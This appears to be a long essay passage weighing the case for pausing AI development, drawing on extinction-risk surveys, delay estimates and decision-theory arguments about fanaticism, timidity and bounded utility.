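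The one-in-a-million pause remains a long shot even for a government that could impose it tomorrow. Combining many such pauses does not help, because it would take 10,000 of them to lower the risk by one percentage point. Together they would last 100,000 years, and at today's death rate up to 6.2 trillion lives would be lost. Small contributions from many voters can add up to a large effect for a modest total sacrifice, but with these pauses the loss of life grows as fast as the benefit.

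Few of the people arguing about AI could impose a pause alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It describes intense competitive pressure on both companies and countries not to slow down alone. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Only governments acting together could enforce that delay. Signing a statement is much like voting, while the leaders of the United States and China could make the collective choice themselves, and a single AI company is somewhere in between.

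### How likely is extinction from AI?

A pause cannot remove more risk than there is, so estimates of extinction risk set an upper limit on what it could achieve. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result does not show how likely they think extinction is.

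In September the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who works on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano's warning is about losing control, which people might survive. Both statements are individual views rather than a survey of the field, and people who choose to work on AI safety are likely to be more worried than most.

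In the survey that Kauk restates, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is of limited use here because it covered catastrophes far short of extinction.

In a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, 80 specialists in catastrophic risks exchanged arguments at length with 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The groups still disagreed about the chance of human extinction by 2100, with a median estimate of 6% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. These estimates cover every cause, so the estimates for AI alone must be smaller. The superforecasters' record deserves some weight, but it comes from questions that resolved within a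 few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures like the Anthropic researcher's 10% have no data behind them and make a guess look authoritative. None of these numbers comes from observed frequencies, and nobody should base a policy on the difference between 5% and 6%. But the objection applies equally to a confident claim that the risk is negligible. Whether a pause is a long shot depends on much larger differences, such as that between 1% and one in a million, and the surveys are some guide to those.

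The one-year pause has to lower the risk by ten percentage points, so it is possible only if the risk is at least 10%, twice the researchers' median estimate. If the superforecasters are right, even the ten-year pause is impossible, because it would have to remove more risk than AI poses. The one-in-a-million pause is compatible with all these estimates, but it would remove only a tiny part of the danger, one part in 50,000 if the risk is 5%.

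### What could delay achieve?

Even people who agree about the risk disagree about how much a delay would lower it. In the discussion of Grace's *Winning the power to lose*, Greenblatt guessed that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk, because it would massively increase the total amount of safety work. Halving a 10% risk removes five percentage points, and halving a 1% risk removes half a point, which is still 5,000 times the reduction from the one-in-a-million pause.

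Barnett doubted that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, and acknowledged saying little there to support this. His belief that technologies become safe through use would explain the doubt, since a halt would stop the learning as well as the danger. But a reduction can be tiny by the standards of this debate without being a long shot. If a five-year slowdown removed only one two-hundredth of a 5% risk, it would lower the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000. Barnett could reasonably reject that trade because of the deaths during the delay, without calling anyone a fanatic.

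Neither of them derives the number from a model of safety research. Bostrom does model the rate at which safety work lowers the risk, and finds that both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch, because a short wait is enough when progress is fast and waiting achieves little when it is slow. The longest worthwhile delays come at intermediate rates, where each year of work helps but leaves plenty still to do. For many of the settings Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. So a year's delay could be worth much more at one stage than at another, and we can infer little about a badly timed pause from an estimate for a "well-timed" one.

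In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland does not think a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI.

Amodei's concrete proposals would delay AI by much less than a year. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of making companies wait before they use a new AI model for their own AI research. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only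 slightly worse. Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day wait.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining for its next frontier model is the clearest recent example of a company choosing to slow down. It moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its models' alignment and to protect their weights, the files a thief would need to copy the models. No particular incident prompted the decision. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). In a passage that StanislavKrym reprints, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

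Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so its harm is small too. If cures also arrive three days later, at most about 510,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. Even if we count only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 16,000. If the risk is 5%, that means removing one part in 800 of it. Six weeks of better security and alignment work at a leading company might achieve that, though nobody has shown that it will. The effect would be small by most standards, but the argument for the delay would not depend on counting future generations.

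Others think that such a short delay is almost useless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and had thought that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but now thinks the figure is closer to 85. If making AI safe takes many years of work, as Lifland believes, a few extra days will leave nearly all of the danger in place. The benefits of a pause may not be proportional to its length, so we cannot calculate what ten years would achieve by scaling up from six weeks.

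### How a pause could make things worse

The argument so far assumes that delay helps, but it might let less careful developers take the lead. A ban restrains only those who obey it, so a government that carried on in secret, or moved the work into its armed forces, could overtake the companies that stopped. Fewer outsiders would also be able to check its researchers' work. Lifland accepts a version of this worry. If talks on an international deal failed and China were determined to race, he would want the United States to end its pause and develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

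The end of a pause could also be dangerous. Chip factories might keep working during the pause, and researchers might keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ended, developers could combine several years of improvements at once, and AI could advance suddenly, leaving less time to notice problems than steady progress would. People call this build-up an overhang. An agreement that also limited chips and research would reduce it, but would need more inspectors with more power.

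A body strong enough to stop AI everywhere might become oppressive, or might keep the ban in place forever. Supporters of a pause reply that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without having created a global tyranny, and that large data centres are no harder to control at present. The comparison is fair for now, but it will weaken if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on less hardware, since inspectors would then have to watch many more computers.

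A long pause also leaves more time for other things to go wrong. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 1% chance each year of a war, pandemic or similar shock that leads to worse control of AI, even if the US government is already acting strongly against the danger. Over ten years, that comes to nearly 10%. If such a shock raised the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, a ten-year pause would add almost one point of risk. To reduce the risk by one point on net, the pause would have to remove about two points in other ways.

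One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote, "This works only if it is done internationally", and added that "a bad implementation can make things worse." Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Neither concludes that every pause would backfire, and the dangers depend heavily on design. An agreement with inspections, a limit on chips and a clear way to end would avoid many of these dangers. But a government has to judge the pause it is likely to get, which may be worse than the one its advisers designed.

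Because a pause could help or harm, its risk reduction is an average over both possibilities. Suppose that a ten-year pause has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by three percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by two. Its expected risk reduction is

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 percentage point,

the same as for the ten-year pause. If the chances were the other way round, 40% for the benefit and 60% for the harm, the expected reduction would be zero. Informed people could hold either view.

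This is a serious problem for the one-in-a-million pause, apart from fanaticism. A ten-year halt to AI would change a great deal, so a net effect of one in a million would most likely be the small difference between large benefits and large harms. In the example with no expected reduction, raising the chance of the benefit from 40% to 40.002% would reduce risk by one in a million, and lowering it by the same amount would increase risk equally. Nobody can estimate the effects of a decade-long halt that precisely. Someone who maximises expected value can still act on a best guess, but they would then be accepting up to 620 million deaths because of an estimated reduction in risk that the next piece of evidence might well turn into an increase.

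## Why fanaticism is hard to accept and hard to reject

A view can seem absurd and still be no worse than its rivals, and several philosophers think that people who reject fanaticism have to accept something just as strange. So the apparent absurdity of fanaticism isn't enough to refute an argument that depends on it, though critics who call the case for the one-in-a-million pause fanatical often assume it is.

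We also have some reason to distrust our sense of what is absurd when probabilities are small. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites experiments in which many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The ten-year pause lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so people who think this way would dismiss it as readily as the one-in-a-million pause. But their mistake about 1% does not show that they are wrong about one in a million. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) argues that fanaticism looks worse the more carefully we think about it.

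### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a story. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, then 1,000 years with probability 0.999<sup>3</sup>, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket 0.1% less likely to work.

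| Swaps made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | about 50% |
| 4,603 | 10<sup>4,603</sup> | about 1% |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

After 50,000 swaps, you will almost certainly die that night. The last ticket seems far worse than the first, even though each swap looked worth making.

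Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to rank gambles has one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory is in effect fanatical, since it implies that any sure payoff is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A timid theory implies that, at some point, no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly we define "slight". A non-transitive theory can rank one option above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third.

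The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, then for any sure payoff there is a larger one that is better despite being slightly less likely. Repeating this step produces a chain of gambles, each better than the one before, until the probability is as small as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble in the chain is better than the sure payoff at the start, which makes the theory reckless.

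The same reasoning applies to lives. Cutting a probability by 0.1% about 13,800 times takes it from certainty to one in a million. Anyone who thinks enough extra lives could justify each cut must accept that a one-in-a-million chance of saving some huge number of people is better than saving 620 million for certain.

Giving up transitivity would block this conclusion. But someone who preferred each ticket to the one before, and the first ticket to the last, might pay a small fee for every swap, pay again to get the first ticket back, and then start over. Beckstead and Thomas are not drawn to this option, though they think it fair to take it more seriously given the problems with the other two.

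### What timidity costs

Timidity looks less like ordinary prudence when we apply it to particular cases. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organisers change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of wins go wrong and save only 999. This is plainly an improvement. They then raise the usual prize to 100,000 lives and lower the faulty one to 998, which is another improvement. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives, and a faulty win saves nobody. A theory that is timid at this point ranks the original raffle at least as high as the final one, which implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

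Wilkinson uses a similar chain, which starts with saving one life for certain and moves to a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion. But he admits that someone might refuse a trade at some point and consider that a minor drawback if it lets them avoid fanaticism.

Barrett thinks rejecting fanaticism is even less of a problem, because the boundary between a negligible chance and a serious one is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet if we keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Similarly, cutting a chance by 0.1% never seems to make it negligible, but doing so 50,000 times does. This explains well why each swap looks attractive but the whole series does not. But it doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million chance is negligible, which a government deciding about a pause will need to know.

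Wilkinson also considers an anti-fanatic who would not give up saving 620 million lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people, however large, and asks whether they would give up saving one life for that chance. If they would, their ranking changes when we multiply the number of lives at stake in both options by 620 million, even though they count each life equally. If they would not, even the smallest sure benefit outweighs any prize at those odds. Then there must be two almost identical probabilities between one in a million and certainty for which a trivial benefit at the higher probability is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

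The first answer seems easier to accept. Many people would probably let one person die for a small chance of saving trillions but refuse to let 620 million die for the same chance. Wilkinson finds this incoherent if every life has the same value, but that assumes the correct attitude to risk cannot depend on how much is at stake.

### Distant galaxies, ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

We should surely be able to make a choice that affects only our own galaxy without knowing how many people live in other galaxies. Anti-fanatics have trouble keeping even this principle. The following example, adapted from one of Barrett's, has five equally likely states of the world. The long shot has a 20% chance of success, which keeps the table small.

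| Lives | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distant galaxy, whatever we do | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot plus galaxy | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option plus galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose someone prefers the safe option when they look only at the first two rows. With the distant galaxy included, the safe option gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 lives, and the long shot gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000. The long shot now stochastically dominates, meaning it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every total and a higher chance of reaching some. Almost everyone agrees that a dominant option is better, so this person has to switch to the long shot because of people neither option affects. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million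 chance, with a million states instead of five.

Wilkinson's Egyptology objection to anti-fanaticism adapts an older objection to the view that we should maximise average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson supposes that the value of life in ancient Egypt is unconnected to the choice at hand and very uncertain, with a real chance of being extremely high or low. For some patterns of uncertainty, including Egypt makes the long shot dominate the safe option, although it was no better before. An anti-fanatic's decision can therefore depend on how unsure they are about Egyptian history.

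The Indology objection concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, about which we know even less. If years of research revealed exactly how good life there was, we would add the same fixed amount to the value of both options, and Wilkinson argues that this should not change their ranking. An anti-fanatic would then go back to thinking the long shot no better than the safe option. They know this in advance, whatever the research might find, yet they have to prefer the long shot until somebody does the research. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

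### A gamble better than any of its prizes

Fanatics face a similar embarrassment in the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game saves 2 lives if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on without limit. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2 = 1, ¼ × 4 = 1, ⅛ × 8 = 1, and so on), so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore choose the game over saving any finite number of people. But the game always ends by saving some finite number of people, so they prefer it to every result it could have.

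Rejecting expected value does not remove the problem, because Beckstead and Thomas use fanaticism itself to build a game that is better than each of its own prizes. For any prize, a fanatic must accept that there is a second prize so large that a ½ chance of it is better than the first for certain. There is also a third so large that a ¼ chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. The game offers all of these chances together.

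This can lead a fanatic through a losing series of trades. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) considers two separate games, one slightly better than the other. Suppose the standard game saves 2, 4, 8 or more lives, as before, and the improved game saves 3, 5, 9 or more, always one extra. A fanatic offered either game takes the improved one, and it comes out at 9 lives. The organisers then offer to exchange that result for a turn at the standard game. The fanatic prefers the standard game to any fixed number of lives, so they accept, and would have accepted after any other result. They always end up with the standard game, even though they could have kept the result of the improved game, which dominates it.

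This trap works only if the prizes have no upper limit. If the game stopped after 100 tosses, its expected value would be 100 lives, so a player who had won 128 would keep them. Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future lives is enormous but finite. The St Petersburg game is therefore a problem for fanaticism as a general principle, but someone who defends the one-in-a-million pause without accepting that principle can avoid it.

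Fanaticism also has a more practical problem, which is that a consistent fanatic may have no idea whether to slow AI down. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any sure finite good, the same chance of an infinite good must be at least as good. Beckstead and Thomas call the result "infinity obsession". Applied to AI, it makes both the 620 million deaths and the 10<sup>52</sup> lives irrelevant, because all that matters is whether a pause makes an infinitely good outcome more or less likely. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping our descendants to flourish may be the best way to pursue infinite goods as well as finite ones. This offers little guidance about AI, since advanced AI might be better than people at finding an infinite good if there is one.

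### Principles that both sides break

Russell proves that fanatics, like anti-fanatics, can't ignore distant galaxies and ancient civilisations, so these are not a decisive objection to anti-fanaticism. He adds one extra coin to the St Petersburg game and uses it to define two more games, A and B. In the table, "heads, 2" means that the extra coin lands heads and the main coin first lands heads on its second toss. The columns continue in the same way forever.

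| Lives | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Game A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Game B | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Two standard games | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Game A gives a ½ chance of 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3 and a ⅛ chance of 7, always one life fewer than the standard game at the same odds. The standard game is therefore better than A, and for the same reason better than B. If we could always ignore what happens in a distant galaxy, a standard game here and another there would have to be better than A here and B there. But the two combinations save the same number of lives in every column. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance, and thinks lives in one galaxy can always make up for lives in another, must accept that distant events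 sometimes matter.

The Indology objection is no stronger. It assumes that you should not think one option better than another if you will stop thinking so whatever you learn. Fanatics break this rule when they choose the improved St Petersburg game over the standard one, because they know they will stop thinking it better once they see its result. So Wilkinson's premises contradict one another. Russell finds that weaker versions of the principles, which apply only to simpler gambles, still support fanaticism, but he sees no good reason to trust them once the general versions have failed.

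People who ignore small chances also change their minds predictably. Barrett imagines two boxes that have a 10% chance of both being winners and are otherwise both losers. If they are winners, the safe box holds $1,000 and the risky box has an even chance of holding $1 million or nothing. If they are losers, the safe box holds $10 and the risky box $20. Someone who ignores chances of 5% or less will disregard the million, which has a 5% chance overall, and prefer the safe box. Once they learn whether the boxes are winners or losers, they will prefer the risky box either way. They might therefore pay for the safe box and then pay again to exchange it. Barrett accepts that this counts against ignoring small chances, but thinks that fanatics' own inconsistencies are at least as worrying.

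Russell finds every consistent position very strange and is not confident in any of them. That is a fair assessment of the arguments from distant events, since they cause problems for every position.

### Going round in a circle

Tarsney argues against anti-fanaticism without relying on these disputed principles. His argument applies to the broad form of anti-fanaticism, which also covers small differences in probability and is the form a critic of the pause needs. He assumes that there is no best possible outcome, that getting a better outcome for sure is preferable to getting a worse one for sure, and that rational preferences do not run in a circle. He then proves that these three assumptions are inconsistent with broad anti-fanaticism.

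A version with four equally likely states shows how the proof works. In this version, an anti-fanatic always prefers a sure gain of one unit to a 25-percentage-point increase in the chance of something better, however much better it is. Real anti-fanatics would ignore only far smaller increases, but that just adds steps to the proof.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
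| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After trade 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After trade 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After trade 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After trade 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade adds one unit in every state and then takes five units away in a single state. The anti-fanatic accepts all four trades and goes from a certain 5 to a certain 4. Since they also prefer 5 to 4, their preferences are cyclic.

The same thing can happen with pauses. Suppose humanity's survival is worth a quadrillion lives and a government faces a million separate choices like the one-in-a-million pause. Every refusal saves 620 million lives for certain and adds one in a million to the risk of extinction. After a million refusals, the government has saved 620 trillion lives but made extinction certain, so it would have done better to accept every pause. A government that refuses such pauses "whatever the stakes" is committed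 to this result whenever survival is worth more than the break-even stake of 620 trillion lives.

Barrett's preferred view, which ignores tiny chances of making a difference, leads to the same kind of trouble. In his example, someone who ignores chances of 5% exchanges a certain $1 million for $50 plus a 95% chance of the million, and then for $100 plus a 90% chance. If the offers continued, 20 exchanges would leave them with $1,000 and no chance of the million.

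An anti-fanatic might accept the circle. Tarsney notes that a person who ignores only differences below 10<sup>−15</sup> may need at least 10<sup>15</sup> steps to complete it, so nobody could easily exploit them. He still considers accepting the circle a serious drawback. But his proof doesn't establish fanaticism either. It shows only that we cannot always refuse a long shot, whereas fanaticism requires us to always accept one when the prize is big enough.

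Tarsney's permissive view avoids the circle by letting a rational person choose either a sure gain or a small shift in the odds, as long as they stay consistent with their earlier choices. Someone in the four-state example could make the first three trades and refuse the fourth because they remember that they started with something better. A person can therefore act like an anti-fanatic for a very long time without completing the circle. The view's weakness is that what someone ought to do next can depend on which trades they accepted earlier, even when their current options are the same.

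### Should we expect a theory to cover such cases?

Perhaps we shouldn't demand a rule for every possible gamble. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that Beckstead and Thomas overlook a fourth option, which is to reject formal decision theory as a standard of rationality and treat it as a tool for a limited range of decisions. Physicists use quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and we can likewise use expected value for ordinary choices and disregard it below some vague level of probability.

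In the comments, Richard Chappell objected that people have to choose somehow, with or without a formal theory. Any settled way of responding to all of the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel replied that he need not decide in advance how he would answer offers so remote from his experience.

That reply is reasonable for a bargain with the devil. A government cannot postpone a decision about AI in this way, because doing nothing is also a choice. But it can decide about one pause without adopting a rule for every other gamble, and a single decision cannot be timid or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel's view is most persuasive about the 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of a vast future. Expected value reasoning less clearly fails at one in a million, since engineers and regulators deal with risks of that size.

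### What the charge of fanaticism can settle

Calling the one-in-a-million pause "fanatical" is not enough to reject it. A critic who means that nobody should ever accept such a trade, whatever the stakes, faces the devil's bargains and Tarsney's circle. The critic can avoid both by claiming only that a government may refuse this particular trade, but that doesn't show that accepting it would be irrational.

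Supporters of the pause cannot demand agreement by appealing to expected value either. A common defence of maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run, because luck averages out over many gambles. Wilkinson adds that countless people make moral choices, so even fanatical gambles will work out well overall if people take enough of them. But extinction can happen only once, and a government would have to repeat the one-in-a-million pause about a million times, over ten million years, before it could expect to prevent one extinction.

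Beckstead and Thomas show that if we weigh moral theories against each other the way expected utility theory weighs outcomes, even a slight belief in a reckless theory makes our overall preferences reckless. A minister who was 99% sure that fanaticism is false would then have to support the one-in-a-million pause if the future were large enough. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that we could equally treat this as an objection to weighing theories that way, so uncertainty about the right theory does not settle the question in the supporters' favour. The minister could instead follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true.

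So a reasonable person can accept the argument from the size of the future even for the one-in-a-million pause, or reject it without making a mistake in logic. The case for the ten-year pause does not depend on this dispute, because that pause reduces risk much more.

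## Bounded utility

Someone can reject fanaticism and still weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, ranks options by the probability-weighted average of a number called utility. Better outcomes have higher utility, but utility need not rise in proportion to value. Saving 2,000 people may be exactly twice as good as saving 1,000 and still have less than twice the utility. Utility is bounded if it has an upper and a lower limit. Saving more lives can still always increase utility, but the amount each extra life adds shrinks towards zero.

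A bound on utility rules out the simplest fanatical bets, but it can make a pause in AI development easier to justify.

### Why decision theorists want a limit

The best-known reason to bound utility is the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is greater than any prize it can pay. Karl Menger observed in 1934 that measuring the prizes in utility instead of money does not solve the problem, because if utility is unbounded, large enough prizes still give the game infinite expected utility. Tarsney notes that such games violate the axiom of Continuity and an infinite version of the axiom of Independence, so theorists who want to keep both axioms have a reason to require a bound. Others keep unbounded utility and give up the infinite version of Independence. The game theorist Robert Aumann wanted a bound to avoid fanaticism itself, which he found "about as hard to swallow as the idea of infinite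 utility".

These arguments do not establish where the limit is. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) mentions a justification from neuroscience, that sensations level off because neurons can fire only so fast. Our reactions to disasters that kill enormous numbers of people may level off too, but that would not limit how much the deaths matter. The paper also reports the philosopher Robert Martin's objection that any such limit is subjective and would differ between people and circumstances.

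Economists' models do not settle whether utility is bounded either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models growth and extinction risk from AI, uses a standard formula for the utility of consumption with a parameter *θ* for risk aversion. Utility has a ceiling of 1/(*θ* − 1) if *θ* is above 1, and no ceiling otherwise. The paper tries values from 0.7 to 2, which cover reasonable estimates from the empirical literature, so the evidence is consistent with both bounded and unbounded utility. The paper also warns that the formula takes a preference about one person's consumption over time and applies it to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

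Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory of how good whole populations are, gives a moral reason for a limit on value. A world with a wide range of excellent lives seems better than one with the same number of near-identical lives, so each further copy of an experience should add less value. If the range of valuable experiences is limited, so is the total value. The theory also gives a principled reason to refuse one of the devil's trades, because beyond some point ten times as much happiness would consist almost entirely of near-copies.

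### How a limit stops the simplest long shots

One simple bounded scale is

*u*(*v*) = *v* / (*v* + *K*),

where *v* is the number of good lives and *K* determines how quickly utility levels off. With no lives, utility is 0. With *K* lives it is ½, and as the number grows it approaches 1. Suppose that *K* is a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) lives.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with several riskier ones. Two of the riskier charities save ten lives in expectation, so someone who maximises expected value prefers either of them to the certain rescue. The bounded scale separates them:

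| Option | Expected lives saved | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One life for certain | 1 | 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| A 0.1% chance of 10,000 lives | 10 | about 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| A 10<sup>−26</sup> chance of 10<sup>27</sup> lives | 10 | about 10<sup>−26</sup> |

With bounded utility, the modest gamble is still better than the certain rescue, but the extreme one is far worse. No prize has a utility above 1, so a one-in-a-million chance of any prize has an expected utility of at most 0.000001. Saving 620 million people for certain has a utility of about 0.00062, so it is better than any gamble with a chance of success below about one in 1,600, even if the prize is Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

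### Why the same limit can favour a pause

This scale applies to the total number of lives in each outcome, which is already huge if humanity survives. The one-in-a-million pause therefore differs from the trade that the scale has just ruled out, though it looks similar because it weighs 620 million lives against a one-in-a-million chance of a vast future.

Suppose that a surviving humanity would live 10<sup>16</sup> lives, Bostrom's estimate for a future on Earth, and that extinction would leave roughly none. Survival then has a utility of 0.9999. Near that level, one life more or less changes utility by only about 10<sup>−20</sup>, compared with 10<sup>−12</sup> when the total is close to zero. If the deaths from delay count only where humanity survives, they cost

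620 million × 10<sup>−20</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>−12</sup>,

while extinction costs almost 1. The pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 6 in 10<sup>12</sup>. If utility rose in proportion to the number of lives, the required reduction would be 620 million divided by 10<sup>16</sup>, or about 6 in 10<sup>8</sup>. The limit has made the requirement 10,000 times easier to meet, and the one-in-a-million pause meets it more than 100,000 times over.

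Under any formula in which extra lives add less and less utility, the last 620 million of 10<sup>16</sup> lives contribute less than their proportional share of the total. Forethought suggests a curve that stays almost straight until close to its limit, then flattens sharply. With the same *K*, one version of this curve lowers the required reduction much further, to about 6 in 10<sup>48</sup>.

Tarsney also considers a utility scale that reaches its maximum at the value of a trillion long, happy lives, so that any better outcome has the same utility. If humanity's survival were certain to lead to an outcome above that threshold, the deaths from delay would not lower its utility, and any reduction in risk, however small, would justify them. Tarsney finds this kind of scale implausible.

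Tarsney explains that bounded utility limits the appeal of a tiny chance of a great future, but not the appeal of making a likely great future slightly more likely. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, a sure benefit, such as saving a life, will probably go to a world already close to the upper limit of utility, where it adds little. Preventing extinction would replace a world near the bottom of the scale with one near the top. Someone with bounded utility may therefore prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain.

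### Do the deaths count if humanity dies out?

Tarsney's sure benefit improves every outcome, including those in which humanity goes extinct. If the deaths from delay also count in full there, the result changes completely. Where humanity dies out, the total is small and each life is worth about 10<sup>−12</sup>. With a 10% risk of extinction, the deaths cost

10% × 620 million × 10<sup>−12</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

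The required reduction is now about 6 in 10<sup>5</sup>, ten million times larger than before. The ten-year pause still achieves about 160 times this reduction, but the one-in-a-million pause achieves only about a sixtieth of it.

It is more reasonable to count the deaths that occur during a delay only in scenarios where humanity would survive AI. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and a patient whom the surgery would kill loses nothing by waiting for it.

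But humanity could also survive AI and die out soon afterwards, perhaps in a war or an engineered pandemic. In that case, delaying AI would deprive people of extra years of life. The total number of lives would also stay small, so each death would count almost in full. If the chance of such an early extinction is above about one in 620, the expected loss from delay is greater than any possible gain from the one-in-a-million pause.

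A supporter of that pause who uses this scale must therefore be more than 99.8% sure that humanity will have a long future if it survives AI. Even a trillion lives would take 10,000 years at 100 million births a year, and nothing in the debate over the time of perils justifies such confidence. For the ten-year pause, a 5% chance of a long future is enough.

If utility is unbounded, uncertainty about the future's size tends to strengthen the case for a pause, because the largest estimates dominate the average. If utility is bounded, those estimates add almost nothing, and the possibility of a short future makes the deaths from delay count for more, so the same uncertainty tends to weaken the case.

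### Limiting only the value of future people

A critic may object that the deaths of 620 million people should not become trivial because many others will live later. One way to avoid this is to count present lives in full and limit only the value of future ones. Suppose that all future people together count for at most ten times the present population. Humanity's survival is then worth at most 90.2 billion lives: 8.2 billion present ones and the equivalent of 82 billion future ones. A ten-year delay must lower the risk by at least

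620 million / 90.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

The ten-year pause lowers it by one point and so passes. The one-in-a-million pause falls short by a factor of nearly 7,000, whether the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives or 10<sup>52</sup>.

This scale also has an upper limit, because the number of people alive today is finite. But a present person's life has the same utility whatever comes later, so deaths from delay do not lose weight as the future grows. The scale also avoids Tarsney's circle, in which a government repeatedly accepts more extinction risk to save 620 million lives, until extinction is certain. After about 13 such choices, the government would have saved as many people as are alive today. Further choices would save future people, whose value is limited, so the government would eventually stop accepting the extra risk.

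The limit of ten is arbitrary, however, and a lower one could change the verdict on the ten-year pause, which passes only if the future can count for at least about 6.6 times as much as the present population. The one-in-a-million pause passes only if the future can count for more than 75,000 times as much.

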